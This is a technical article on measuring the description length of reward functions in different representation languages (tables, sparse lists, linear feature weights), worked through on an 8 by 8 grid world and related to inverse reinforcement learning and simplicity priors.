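# Measuring the description length of reward functions in different representation languages

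## What is measured when a reward function is given a length

A reward function assigns a number to each state of an environment, or to each combination of state and action. In reinforcement learning, it defines the agent's goal, which is to collect as much total reward as possible. The description length of a reward function is the number of bits in the shortest expression that represents it in a given language.

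Researchers care about this length because they often use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent pursues some reward competently, but a great many reward functions would usually explain its actions. The customary solution is a form of Occam's razor, which is to choose the function that fits and takes the fewest bits to write down. The number of bits depends on the language. The same goal can be much longer as a table than as a line of code, so an observer who changes language may attribute a different goal to the same behaviour.

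### An agent on a grid

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows each action in each state, a starting state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward on average. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lets the reward depend on the current state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state, but not on earlier history.

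A small example lets us compare lengths in bits. An agent lives on an 8 by 8 grid, with rows and columns numbered 0 to 7. Cell (5,2) is in row 5, column 2. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. A move off the edge leaves it in the same cell. Four reward functions each give a reward of 1 or 0 at each step, depending on the cell the agent occupies.

| Reward | Cells that pay 1 | Number of cells | Optimal behaviour |
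|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5,2) | 1 | walk to the cell and stay |
| B | every cell whose row plus column is odd | 32 | take at most one step, then stay |
| C | (0,6), (2,1), (3,4), (6,0) | 4 | walk to a nearest one of the four and stay |
| D | all of row 7 | 8 | walk to row 7 and remain in it |

B gives reward on half the board, yet half a line of English is enough to specify it. C gives reward on only four cells, but they follow no evident rule, so it is hard to describe them more briefly than by listing them. Which goal is simpler depends on the language used to describe them.

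### The reward that copies the policy

Every policy, however aimless, is optimal for some reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this in one line by assigning a reward of 0 to every action the policy sometimes takes in a given state and −1 to every other action. No policy can total more than 0, and this one totals exactly 0. If the policy is deterministic, it is also the only optimal one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the same construction, with a reward of 1 for the policy's own action and 0 for the rest. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it in fact does.

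An observer learns nothing from a reward function that only restates the policy, and cannot use it to predict what the agent would do if someone moved a wall. It fits the behaviour perfectly, so fit alone cannot rule it out, and its length is supposed to do so.

Take an arbitrary policy on the grid. It makes one of 5 choices in each of 64 cells, so there are $5^{64}$ policies, about $5.4 \times 10^{44}$, and each has its own copying reward. To single out one of them takes

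$$\log_2 5^{64} = 64 \times \log_2 5 = 148.6 \text{ bits},$$

exactly what it takes to single out the policy. (The fraction is an ideal value. A code that numbers all the policies in one long list needs 149 whole bits, and a code that spends 3 bits on each cell separately needs 192.) On a grid of 16 by 16 cells the copy costs 594.4 bits, since it grows with every cell added, whereas "stay in the last row" applies to the larger grid as it stands.

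On this view, a goal is a useful explanation of behaviour when it is much shorter to describe than the behaviour itself. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. In the paper's own grid world, a purely reactive "device" has one of 4 moves assigned to each of 24 possible contexts. Specifying a device therefore takes 48 bits, while specifying one of the four coloured targets as an agent's goal takes 2 bits.

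Some languages exclude copies more crudely, because they cannot express most of them at any length. Rewards A to D depend only on the cell, and there are $2^{64}$ ways to assign 0 or 1 to 64 cells, far fewer than there are policies. At most one policy in about $2.9 \times 10^{25}$ can be the sole optimum of such a reward. An observer who considers only rewards of this kind will therefore almost never find the copy of an arbitrary policy. Anyone who reports that a simplicity penalty removed the degenerate goals should check that the choice of language had not already removed them.

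### Expressions, codewords and prior probability

A reward function has a length only through the expressions that represent it. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah et al., 2021), a paper on inferring tasks in the form of automata from demonstrations, separates expressions from what they represent by defining a *representation class*. This is a set of expressions with two maps. The encoding map gives each expression its own string of bits, whose length is the expression's size, and the meaning map takes each expression to what it represents. In the paper, each expression represents a set of paths that count as carrying out a task. If the meanings are reward functions instead, the same two maps define a representation language for rewards.

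Expressions of different sizes can have the same meaning. "Row 7", "the row after row 6" and a list of eight cells all stand for D, and the description length of D is the size of the smallest one. Finding one expression for D therefore gives only an upper limit on its description length, unless the language is small enough to search exhaustively.

To turn lengths into probabilities, we also need the code to be a *prefix code*, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another. A reader who receives the bits one at a time then knows when each codeword has ended. A prefix code for the four rewards could use 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The codewords 0, 1, 00 and 01 are all different but do not form a prefix code, because 00 could be one codeword or 0 sent twice.

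The lengths $L_1, L_2, \dots$ of the codewords in any prefix code obey Kraft's inequality:

$$\sum_i 2^{-L_i} \le 1.$$

To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write the results as bits. The chance that the sequence starts with a given codeword of $L$ bits is $2^{-L}$. No codeword is the start of another, so the sequence can start with at most one of them, and these chances add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with exactly those lengths.

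Non-negative numbers that sum to at most 1 can serve as prior probabilities, so a reward function with a codeword of $L$ bits gets the prior probability $2^{-L}$. Conversely, a prior probability of $p$ corresponds to an ideal length of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A ten-bit difference in length therefore gives prior odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. If the sum is less than 1, the observer can divide each probability by it, which shifts every length by the same amount and preserves their order. In the code above, A has a prior of 1/2 and C has a prior of 1/8. Exchanging their codewords would make C the most probable and still satisfy Kraft's inequality, which limits how many functions can have short codewords but not which ones.

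That limit is enough to keep clever coding from undermining the argument about copies. In any prefix code, at most $2^{128}$ codewords have 128 bits or fewer, so fewer than one policy in 1.5 million can have a copying reward that short. The choice of language determines which policies have these short rewards.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues require only that different expressions get different strings. The strings 0, 1, 00 and 01 meet this requirement, but their sum in Kraft's inequality is 1.5, above the limit of 1 for a prefix code. Starting each string with a header that gives its length produces a prefix code and adds few bits. A standard header, the Elias gamma code, takes 13 bits for a string of length 100. Thirteen bits can still change which of two short goals has the shorter description, and published sizes are not always comparable because not all of them come from prefix codes.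 *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) already meets the stricter condition, since no successful program there is a prefix of another.

### The other half of the score

Length alone would make a hopeless criterion. The function that pays 0 everywhere is about as short as a reward can be, and under it every policy is optimal. The observer must also charge for whatever the reward leaves unexplained. By Bayes' rule the posterior probability of a reward function $R$ is proportional to $2^{-L(R)}$ times the probability of the observed actions given $R$. Take logarithms and reverse the sign, and the most probable reward function is the one with the lowest total score:

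$$\text{total score} = L(R) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{actions} \mid R)}.$$

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* uses an objective of the same model-plus-data form, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues likewise minimise the size of a task together with the "surprise" of the demonstrations. They compute surprise with natural logarithms, so multiplying it by 1.44 converts it to bits.

The second term requires an assumption about how the agent chooses actions given a reward. Suppose, as Orseau and colleagues do for a perfectly rational agent, that it picks evenly among the actions that are optimal in its cell, and that the observer sees one action in each of the 64 cells. Under the all-zero reward, every action is optimal everywhere, so each observation takes $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits to encode and the whole set takes 148.6. The copying reward predicts every action, so the observations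 need no additional bits, but the reward itself is 148.6 bits long. The two degenerate explanations therefore have the same total length, apart from the few bits needed to write down the zero function, and a non-degenerate reward must have a shorter total than either to be preferred.

Reward A does so easily when the agent is heading for (5,2). In the 14 other cells of row 5 and column 2 only one action is optimal, and at (5,2) itself only "stay" is. In each of the remaining 49 cells two moves bring the agent equally close, so the observer needs one bit to specify which it took. Specifying all the actions therefore takes 49 bits, and A beats the zero function in any language that can express A in fewer than 99.6 bits. Each newly observed cell adds 1.32 or 2.32 bits to A's advantage over the zero function, so an observer who has seen only three or four steps may be right to attribute no goal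 at all.

Orseau and colleagues point to a difficulty in weighing the two terms against each other. In one version of their scheme, the prior on devices takes computing time into account, but the time agents spend planning is not counted. They warn that if any device can also be described as an agent, everything may then look like an agent. They suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, with a prior of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$ for a reward function of length $\ell$. This remedy is ad hoc, and it shows that a length in bits has no fixed evidential weight until the observer has decided which other resources, such as planning time, to count.

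Armstrong and Mindermann raise a more serious objection by dropping the assumption that the observer knows how the agent plans. The observer must now infer a pair consisting of a reward function and a *planner*, which is any rule, sensible or not, that turns reward functions into policies. Given the shortest pair that yields the observed policy, a program can run the planner on the reward function to obtain the policy, build the reward function that copies it, and pair that reward function with a planner that maximizes immediate reward. In any language where these operations are short, they add only a small constant length that does not grow with the policy. The copying pair is therefore within a small constant of the shortest pair, and the length penalty fails to exclude it. The penalty also fails to exclude reversed goals, because reversing both the reward function and the planner produces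 the same behaviour at almost the same length.

This does not contradict the figure of 148.6 bits, which is the length of a copy of an *arbitrary* policy, or of any policy in a language that can only list actions. A language that can run a planner can write the copy as "whatever an optimal agent would do under A". Fixing the planner does not help much either. Suppose an agent pursues A and always finishes its vertical moves before its horizontal ones. Reward A still needs 49 bits to specify how the agent breaks ties. A program that plans for A, applies the tie-breaking habit and rewards the resulting actions needs no bits for the ties, so it gives a shorter total description if its extra instructions take fewer than 49 bits. On a 16 by 16 grid, the ties take 225 bits and the instructions are about as long as before. Rich languages therefore allow short copies of goal-directed policies, and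 the penalty is strongest in languages too poor to describe planning.

### Rewards as syntax

Measuring a length also requires choosing what it is the length of. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics, where two sentences of different form can describe the same event. They count the reward function itself as syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and on their account a reward function's meaning is the ordering of policies it induces, from better to worse. A bit string encodes an expression, the expression stands for a reward function, and the reward function stands for a set of preferences over behaviour. Many expressions can stand for the same reward function, and many reward functions can stand for the same preferences.

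Potential-based shaping is an example of a change of form that preserves meaning. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The optimal behaviour does not change. A runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time must also penalise herself for falling behind it, or her best plan is to improve, slacken and improve again forever. On the grid, suppose we give each cell a random potential of 0 or 1 and shape reward A with these potentials. The agent still walks to (5,2) and stays there, but at least fifteen in sixteen of the possible resulting functions need more than 60 bits in any prefix code. Watching the agent in this one environment will not reveal which of these functions it has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward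 Learning* (2022) proves that even a policy which shows every optimal action determines the reward only up to transformations that preserve optimality.

Some preferences cannot be expressed by any reward function, so they have no length. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states and two actions, and therefore four policies, in which any reward that makes a certain three of the policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. A preference for only those three is clear, but no language whose expressions stand for rewards of this kind can express it.

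One could define the length of the preferences themselves as the length of the shortest reward function that induces them, but this minimum runs over infinitely many functions as well as all their expressions, and it still depends on the language. Abel and Ho observe that questions about description length might arise if theorists started from preferences instead of rewards, and that these questions have been somewhat absent so far. The lengths in general use are lengths of functions. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, so the functions to score on the grid are A to D exactly as they stand, with values 0 and 1.

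## Tables and lists of rewarded states

The most direct way to write down a reward function is a table that gives the value for each cell in a fixed order. With $N$ entries and $b$ bits per entry, the table takes $N \times b$ bits. Rewards A to D use only the values 0 and 1, so each takes 64 bits. So does every other assignment of 0 or 1 to the cells, including the function that is 0 everywhere. If the table allows 256 levels of reward, at 8 bits per value, each function takes 512 bits.

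A table therefore cannot rank goals. Equal lengths correspond to a uniform prior and add the same amount to every total score, so an observer who minimises the total picks the reward function that best predicts the actions. The problem is worst in a language that can express copies of policies. A table of rewards for state-action pairs has $64 \times 5 = 320$ entries. Suppose the observer has seen one action in every cell from an agent heading for (5,2). Reward A then totals 320 + 49 = 369 bits, while the reward that copies the agent's policy predicts every action and totals 320 bits. No function in this language can have a lower total than the copy, whatever the agent is doing.

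### Precision and the number of entries

Published work rarely restricts rewards to 0 and 1. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a thesis, treats the reward as a vector with one entry per state-action pair, each a real number between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Writing a real number exactly would take infinitely many bits, as *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* points out. In practice, one chooses a precision $\delta$ and encodes each entry to within $\delta$ of its true value, which takes about $\log_2(R_{\max}/\delta)$ bits. If $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 1/256, each entry takes 8 bits, and each halving of $\delta$ adds one bit per entry.

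| Reward depends on | Entries | 1 bit each | 8 bits each | 32 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell | 64 | 64 | 512 | 2,048 |
| cell and action | 320 | 320 | 2,560 | 10,240 |
| cell, action and next cell | 20,480 | 20,480 | 163,840 | 655,360 |

In the largest table, 20,160 of the 20,480 entries describe moves that cannot happen, because each action on the grid leads to only one next cell.

Within one kind of table, these figures are the same for every reward function, so they don't affect which one the observer prefers, but they do affect whether the observer prefers any of them to a plain list of the agent's actions, which takes 148.6 bits. With one bit per cell, A has a total score of 64 + 49 = 113 bits, which is shorter than the list. With 8 bits per cell, its total is 561 bits, so the observer does better to describe the agent without a goal, even though A doesn't use the 448 extra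 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes the same problem for neural networks, where sending a model's parameters before the data requires rounding the parameters, and the choice of rounding affects the trade-off between the two parts.

### Sending only the cells that pay

A table for A has 63 zeros and a single 1, so it is shorter to list only the rewarded cell. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) does this in its notation, which defines the decision process with a set of goal states instead of a reward function.

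To turn such a set into bits, send the number $k$ of rewarded cells, then which cells they are. There are $N+1$ possible values of $k$, from 0 to $N$, and $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ cells out of $N$. If all the values of $k$ get equal codewords, and likewise all the choices for a given $k$, the length is

$$L = \log_2(N+1) + \log_2 \binom{N}{k}.$$

This is a prefix code. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that a reader who has decoded the first part of a two-part code knows how to decode the second. In this code, the reader also knows where the second part ends.

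| Reward | $k$ | Bits for $k$ | Bits for which cells | Sparse code | One-bit table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6.02 | 6.00 | 12.0 | 64 |
| C | 4 | 6.02 | 19.28 | 25.3 | 64 |
| D | 8 | 6.02 | 32.04 | 38.1 | 64 |
| B | 32 | 6.02 | 60.67 | 66.7 | 64 |

The checkerboard B takes more bits in the sparse code than as a table, because stating $k$ takes 6.02 bits and saves only 3.33 bits in choosing the cells. On this grid, the sparse code is shorter than the table when $k$ is at most 24 or at least 40, which is true of about 6% of all 0/1 rewards. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016) study the same code for binary strings in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* and find that the fraction of strings it compresses shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the string length $N$ grows.

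Other codes for the same information change the scores by a few bits. One could send the fraction $k/N$ and then code each cell separately, using a shorter codeword for the more common value. Boullé and colleagues call this the simplistic code, and it gives A 13.5 bits and B 70.0. It is longer because it also reserves codewords for strings with the wrong number of ones. Another option is to favour small counts by using $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits for $k$, a code for positive integers that the tutorial describes. This lowers A to 7.0 bits and C to 24.3, and raises D to 39.0 and B to 71.7. The order of the four rewards is the same under all these codes.

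If the rewarded cells can have different values, each value has to be sent too, which adds $k \times b$ bits. With 8 bits per value, A takes 20.0 bits, C 57.3, D 102.1 and B 322.7. If the cells all share one value, it is sent only once and adds 8 bits to each score.

Unlike the table, the sparse code can penalise copies. With rewards of 0 and 1 on the same 320 state-action pairs, the copy of a deterministic policy assigns 1 to one action in each cell, so it lists 64 pairs and takes 235.2 bits. The all-zero function takes 8.3 bits, or 156.9 in total if it leaves all 148.6 bits of action unexplained. An observer using this code would therefore prefer to attribute no goal to an agent over the copy. For the agent heading for (5,2), A lists five pairs, one for each action in that cell, and takes 43.0 bits. The actions take another 49 bits, which brings the total to 92.0, less than for either the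 copy or the all-zero function.

### What makes a list short

The length of a reward function in the sparse code depends only on how many cells are rewarded, so shuffling the 64 cells doesn't change it. Row 7 takes 38.1 bits, as does any other set of eight cells, though only 16 of the roughly 4.4 billion such sets are full rows or columns. B's pattern doesn't shorten its description either. On a 16 by 16 grid, "all of the last row" takes 91.1 bits and the checkerboard takes 259.7, although their English descriptions are no longer than before. B and D are considerably shorter in programs and other languages that can describe patterns.

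For 0/1 rewards, a short list can also describe a reward that is 1 in almost every cell, by listing the exceptions. "Every cell except (5,2)" takes 12.0 bits, the same as A. If the code sends a separate value for every non-zero cell, the two lengths are no longer equal, and the choice of default value matters. For example, a reward of −1 for every step except the last needs an entry for almost every cell if the default is 0, but only a very short list if the default is −1.

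In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) treat sparsity as a sufficient but not necessary condition for a reward to be easy to understand. A dense reward can also be easy to understand if, for example, it has one value in one region of the world and another value elsewhere. Their method searches over potential-based shaping for an equivalent reward that is easier to read. One of their tests starts with a reward of 1 on a single square of a 10 by 10 grid. Shaping this reward by the distance to the goal, or at random, gives non-zero rewards all over the grid, and the search recovers a reward close to the original.

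This matters for description length because the sparse code encodes the function as written, and shaping can make A very long. An observer who wants the length of the goal, rather than of one version of it, has to run a search like this first, and the search may not find a short version. When Jenner and Gleave applied their method on the grid to rewards learned from demonstrations or preference comparisons, the results were still noisy. They conclude that the learned functions were not just shaped versions of the true reward.

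Jenner and Gleave's search minimises the average absolute value of the reward, or a logarithmic version of it, because the number of non-zero rewards has no useful gradient. The average can rank rewards differently from the count. For example, sixty-four cells with a reward of 0.01 each have a smaller sum than a single cell with a reward of 1, but they make a much longer list. Rescaling a reward also changes the sum, and Jenner and Gleave keep the scale fixed.

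### A sparsity prior for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use sparsity as a substitute for a general simplicity prior. They reason that specifying rewards for a few transitions (steps from a state by a particular action) is much simpler than specifying them for all transitions. They call a policy goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to come from optimising a random reward function than from choosing actions at random.

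For an environment with $N$ transitions, they draw $k$ uniformly from 1 to $N$, choose $k$ transitions at random without replacement, give each of them a reward between −1 and 1, and take an optimal policy for the result. They call this uniform sparsity sampling. The probability of choosing a particular set of $k$ transitions is $\frac{1}{N} \times 1/\binom{N}{k}$, which corresponds to a length of

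$$\log_2 N + \log_2 \binom{N}{k}.$$

This is the sparse code without the case $k = 0$. The difference is 0.04 bits for 40 transitions and 0.02 bits for 64. Storing the reward values adds $b$ bits for each rewarded transition, where $b$ depends on the chosen precision.

Most of the rewards this procedure generates are not sparse. The average of $k$ is $(N+1)/2$, so about half the transitions carry a reward, and with 40 transitions only one draw in ten has four or fewer rewarded transitions. Each value of $k$ has the same total probability, which is split among 40 possible sets of transitions when $k$ is 1 and about 138 billion when $k$ is 20. A particular reward on one transition therefore gets a much higher prior than a particular reward on twenty, even before counting the bits for values. To favour sparse goals as a class, a prior would have to give more probability to small $k$, as the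 code with $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits does.

In their smallest experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was (a self-loop). They drew rewards by sparsity sampling for half of the environments and computed optimal policies for them, then assigned random policies to the other half. They trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart without seeing the rewards. If a classifier assigns probability $p$ to a policy being optimal for a sampled reward, the policy's estimated goal-directedness is $p/(1-p)$.

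The most useful feature was the number of self-loops in the policy. Policies with fewer self-loops were more likely to be optimal for some sampled reward. The next most useful features were the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits and then how long the policy takes to enter a loop. Combining features improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did little better than logistic regression.

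That makes sense, since an agent that can reach a better state should not stay where it is. But the pattern holds for typical optimal policies under this particular prior, and it can mislead about particular goals. On the 8 by 8 grid, a random policy stays put in 19.2 cells on average, counting attempts to move off the edge. A policy optimal for A stays put in one cell, while a policy optimal for B stays put in 32. A detector that relied on self-loops alone would therefore rate the B agent as less goal-directed than a random one.

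Other results suggest that sparsity itself contributed little. Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers to distinguish policies optimal for sparsity-sampled rewards from policies optimal for rewards drawn on every transition, but their features and architectures were not good enough to tell them apart. This is unsurprising if half of the transitions have rewards even in the "sparse" case. In environments where actions had randomly generated probabilistic effects, 10,000 random reward functions produced a nearly uniform spread of optimal policies, and the most common policy appeared one to three times. Making the rewards sparser did not make the spread less uniform.

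Xu and Rivera made the contrast much stronger in Taxi, a standard game with 500 states and 6 actions in which the agent picks up and delivers a passenger. There they gave substantial rewards to only 5 states (1%), and identifying those states takes 37.9 bits. A graph neural network could distinguish policies trained on such rewards from policies trained on dense rewards, which cover every state. It was less clear what the networks had learned. They rated policies trained on Taxi's own reward as strongly dense, and when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops, its rating hardly changed. A companion post, *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, reports that the classifiers correctly rated new policies that intuitively seemed coherent or incoherent, but the paper calls its tests of generalisation inconclusive.

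The paper also suggests replacing sparsity with compressibility and defining rewards over human concepts instead of individual states. Either change would let a goal like D have a short description because of its regularity.

### Later uses of sparsity

Researchers have continued to use sparsity to choose between rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to select, from the rewards consistent with an expert's policy, one that rarely changes over time. A reward that is non-zero everywhere can then still count as simple if it stays the same from one step to the next. In the thesis on reward design, the aim is a reward that is sparse, so that people can check it more easily, but also informative enough for an agent to learn from. Making a reward informative tends to make it denser, so the reward an engineer gives an agent may have a much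 longer description than the goal the engineer has in mind.

In reinforcement learning, "sparse" often means instead that the agent rarely receives a non-zero reward. Reward A has a short list but is not sparse in this sense, because the agent receives a non-zero reward at every step once it has arrived. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) criticises measures based on how often the agent is rewarded because they do not account for how rewards depend on earlier events. It proposes a "structural" measure of whether an automaton can reproduce the reward while leaving out the history needed to solve the task.

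With a list of rewarded cells, the reward cannot depend on the agent's history. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) discusses an agent that keeps returning to its starting position and repeating the same cycle, a simple task that takes many redundant state-action rewards to encode. On the grid, "go back and forth between opposite corners" is a short instruction, but rewarding both corners does not produce that behaviour, because the agent does best by walking to the nearer corner and staying there.

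## Weights on named features

A list of rewarded cells gains nothing from the fact that eight of them form a row. A linear reward function can use that fact, provided that someone has named the row beforehand. It scores a state by adding up weighted features:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_M\phi_M(s).$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ is a fixed function of the state, such as 1 if the cell is in row 7 and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is its weight. Features can also depend on the action and the next state. The $M$ features make up the feature menu. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) explains that this form is common in inverse reinforcement learning because the space of all reward functions is extremely large. With a menu, the observer has to learn only the $M$ weights. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*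 (2018) uses only yes/no features, and notes that other features can always be converted into yes/no features, though this increases the number of features.

The post *Goal completion* gives the example of a rocket that has to dock with a space station. The rocket's position, velocity and acceleration can combine in 70,000 ways, so a table with 16 bits per entry would take 1.12 million bits. But the reward is −1 for every turn before docking, −10 for each uncomfortable acceleration and −1,000 for each lethal one. Four features capture this reward, and their 16-bit weights take 64 bits in total.

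### Bits for a linear reward

To write down a linear reward, send the number $k$ of non-zero weights, then which features they belong to, then each weight in $b$ bits:

$$L = \log_2(M+1) + \log_2\binom{M}{k} + k\,b.$$

Suppose the menu for the 8 by 8 grid has eight yes/no features: "is cell (5,2)", "odd cell" (row plus column is odd), "row 7", "row 0", "column 0", "column 7", "top half" and "left half". Suppose every non-zero weight is 1, so $b = 0$. Rewards A, B and D each need one feature, so each takes $\log_2 9 + 3 = 6.2$ bits. Reward B, the checkerboard, had the longest description of the four as a list, but now ties for the shortest.

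C has no description length in this language because no linear reward can express it. Cells (2,1) and (2,3) have the same values for all eight features, so every linear reward gives them the same value, but C gives a reward in (2,1) and not in (2,3). An observer who can only use this language and watches an agent pursue C has to attribute some other goal to the agent, or none.

If the menu is replaced with 16 features, one for each row and one for each column, D takes $\log_2 17 + 4 = 8.1$ bits. The other three rewards cannot be expressed, because a cell's reward is now its row's weight plus its column's weight. This means that in any rectangle of cells, the rewards at the two pairs of opposite corners must have equal sums. In A, the rewards at (5,2) and (0,0) sum to 1, while those at (5,0) and (0,2) sum to 0. B and C also violate this condition.

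| Reward | Sparse list | Eight mixed features | Rows and columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 6.2 | inexpressible |
| B | 66.7 | 6.2 | inexpressible |
| C | 25.3 | inexpressible | inexpressible |
| D | 38.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 |

An observer with the row and column menu can still approximate A. A weight of 1 on row 5 and another on column 2 gives a reward of 2 at (5,2), 1 at the other 14 cells on the two lines, and 0 elsewhere. This "cross" reward takes 11.0 bits to describe. It leads the agent to (5,2), but not by every route that is optimal under A. The agent earns reward as soon as it reaches either line, so it goes to the nearer line first. In 38 of the 49 cells where two moves are optimal under A, only one of them is optimal under the cross reward.

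A linear reward can also have exactly the same optimal actions as A. Each row's weight is minus its distance from row 5, and each column's weight is minus its distance from column 2. The reward is then minus the number of steps to (5,2), and every shortest route is equally good. This "distance" reward needs 14 non-zero weights. The row and column language therefore cannot express A itself, but it can express A's optimal behaviour with a much longer description.

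### Three ways to charge for weights

The crudest penalty counts the non-zero weights. It ranks D first, then the cross, then the distance reward, but it isn't in bits, so the observer has to decide how much each non-zero weight should count against the fit to the actions.

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Unlike a count of nonzero weights, it keeps the optimisation convex if the rest of the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) argue for a convex formulation, saying that non-convex ones are a problem where robustness and reproducibility are critical. They build on Ng and Russell's original method, which course slides from Brown University (2024) describe as combining a sparsity penalty with an upper limit on the reward.

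The L1 penalty can be read as a code based on a Laplace prior. The prior's density is $\frac{\lambda}{2}e^{-\lambda|w|}$, so a weight $w$ takes $1.44\lambda|w|$ bits plus a constant that depends on the precision. For whole-number weights, a convenient version gives $w$ the probability $\frac{1}{3} \times 2^{-|w|}$, so each weight takes $1.58 + |w|$ bits, including the weights that are zero.

| Reward (row and column menu) | Non-zero weights | Sum of absolute weights | Laplace code | Full code, 4 bits per weight | Full code, 8 bits per weight |
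|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 25.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 26.4 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| cross | 2 | 2 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 27.0 |
| distance | 14 | 36 | 61.4 | 67.0 | 123.0 |

The 25.4 bits for zeros are the same for every reward on the menu, so people who use an L1 penalty usually drop them, but they matter when comparing menus. On a menu of 1,000 features, the Laplace code uses 1,585 bits to encode the zero function, and the full code uses 10.

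The L1 penalty, like the average that Jenner and Gleave minimise, depends on the scale of the reward. This scale does not affect the behaviour of an optimal agent, but many methods assume that the agent chooses better actions with higher probability and sometimes errs. Under that assumption, larger weights mean fewer errors, so the penalty increases with the agent's reliability as well as with the complexity of its goal.

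Precision can decide which reward wins. Suppose the observer sees one action in each of the 64 cells, from an agent that walks to (5,2) and chooses at random whenever two moves are equally good. About 19 of its moves will be mistakes under the cross reward. Orseau and colleagues handle mistakes by averaging over every possible error rate from 0 to 1. With $T$ actions and $m$ mistakes, this costs

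$$\log_2(T+1) + \log_2\binom{T}{m}$$

bits to mark the mistakes, which is the sparse code again, plus the bits to pick each action from the optimal or the non-optimal ones. The actions then cost 55.0 bits under the distance reward and 108.0 under the cross. With 4-bit weights the distance reward has the lower total, 122.0 against 127.0. With 8-bit weights it totals 178.0 and the cross 135.0. Even the zero function, at 158.7, now beats the distance reward, although none of its weights needs the extra precision.

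### What the menu hides

These scores don't include the bits needed to define the features. "Odd cell" divides the board into two sets of 32 cells, and naming it takes 3 bits, the same as naming "is cell (5,2)". Adding C to the feature list would reduce C's length to 6.2 bits too.

In an extreme case, features can depend on the action, and one of the eight is "the action is the one the agent took in this cell". The reward that copies the policy then takes 6.2 bits to describe and predicts every action. The other 142.4 bits of its description have moved into the menu of features. A researcher who adjusts the features until the learned reward fits the demonstrations unintentionally moves some of the description into the menu with each adjustment.

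The observer can include the menu in the description length by writing each feature as a sparse list of cells. If the observer counts only the features that a reward uses, the description length is 18.2 bits for A, 44.2 for D and 72.9 for B. The three rewards no longer tie, and each description is 6.2 bits longer than it was as a plain list.

If the charge covers the whole menu, all eight features come to 364.4 bits. This adds the same amount to every reward on the menu, so it doesn't change their order. It does change whether the observer should use the menu at all. For a single agent heading for (5,2), A would total 419.5 bits, far more than the 148.6 for a plain list of its actions. A menu is a better investment for an observer who expects to watch many agents. If their goals are an even mixture of A, B and D, the menu has saved more than it cost by the twelfth agent. (Features written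 as short programs would cost less, at the price of depending on the programming language.)

### Four items in a video game

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses both a table and a feature menu in one argument about how many reward functions lead an agent to keep its options open. Its main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets.

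Suppose a reward function assigns one number to every possible screen, and only the screen showing after 1,000 steps counts. Far more screens can be reached by leaving the first room than by staying in it. If there are $n$ times as many, rounded down to a whole number, then for any such function, at least $n$ times as many ways of shuffling its numbers among the screens make an optimal agent leave the room as make it stay.

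The reward then becomes four weights, one for each kind of item, and a fixed feature map counts the items in the agent's inventory. At 8 bits each, the weights take 32 bits, however many screens there are. This total doesn't include the description length of the map, which has to recognise a sword on a screen.

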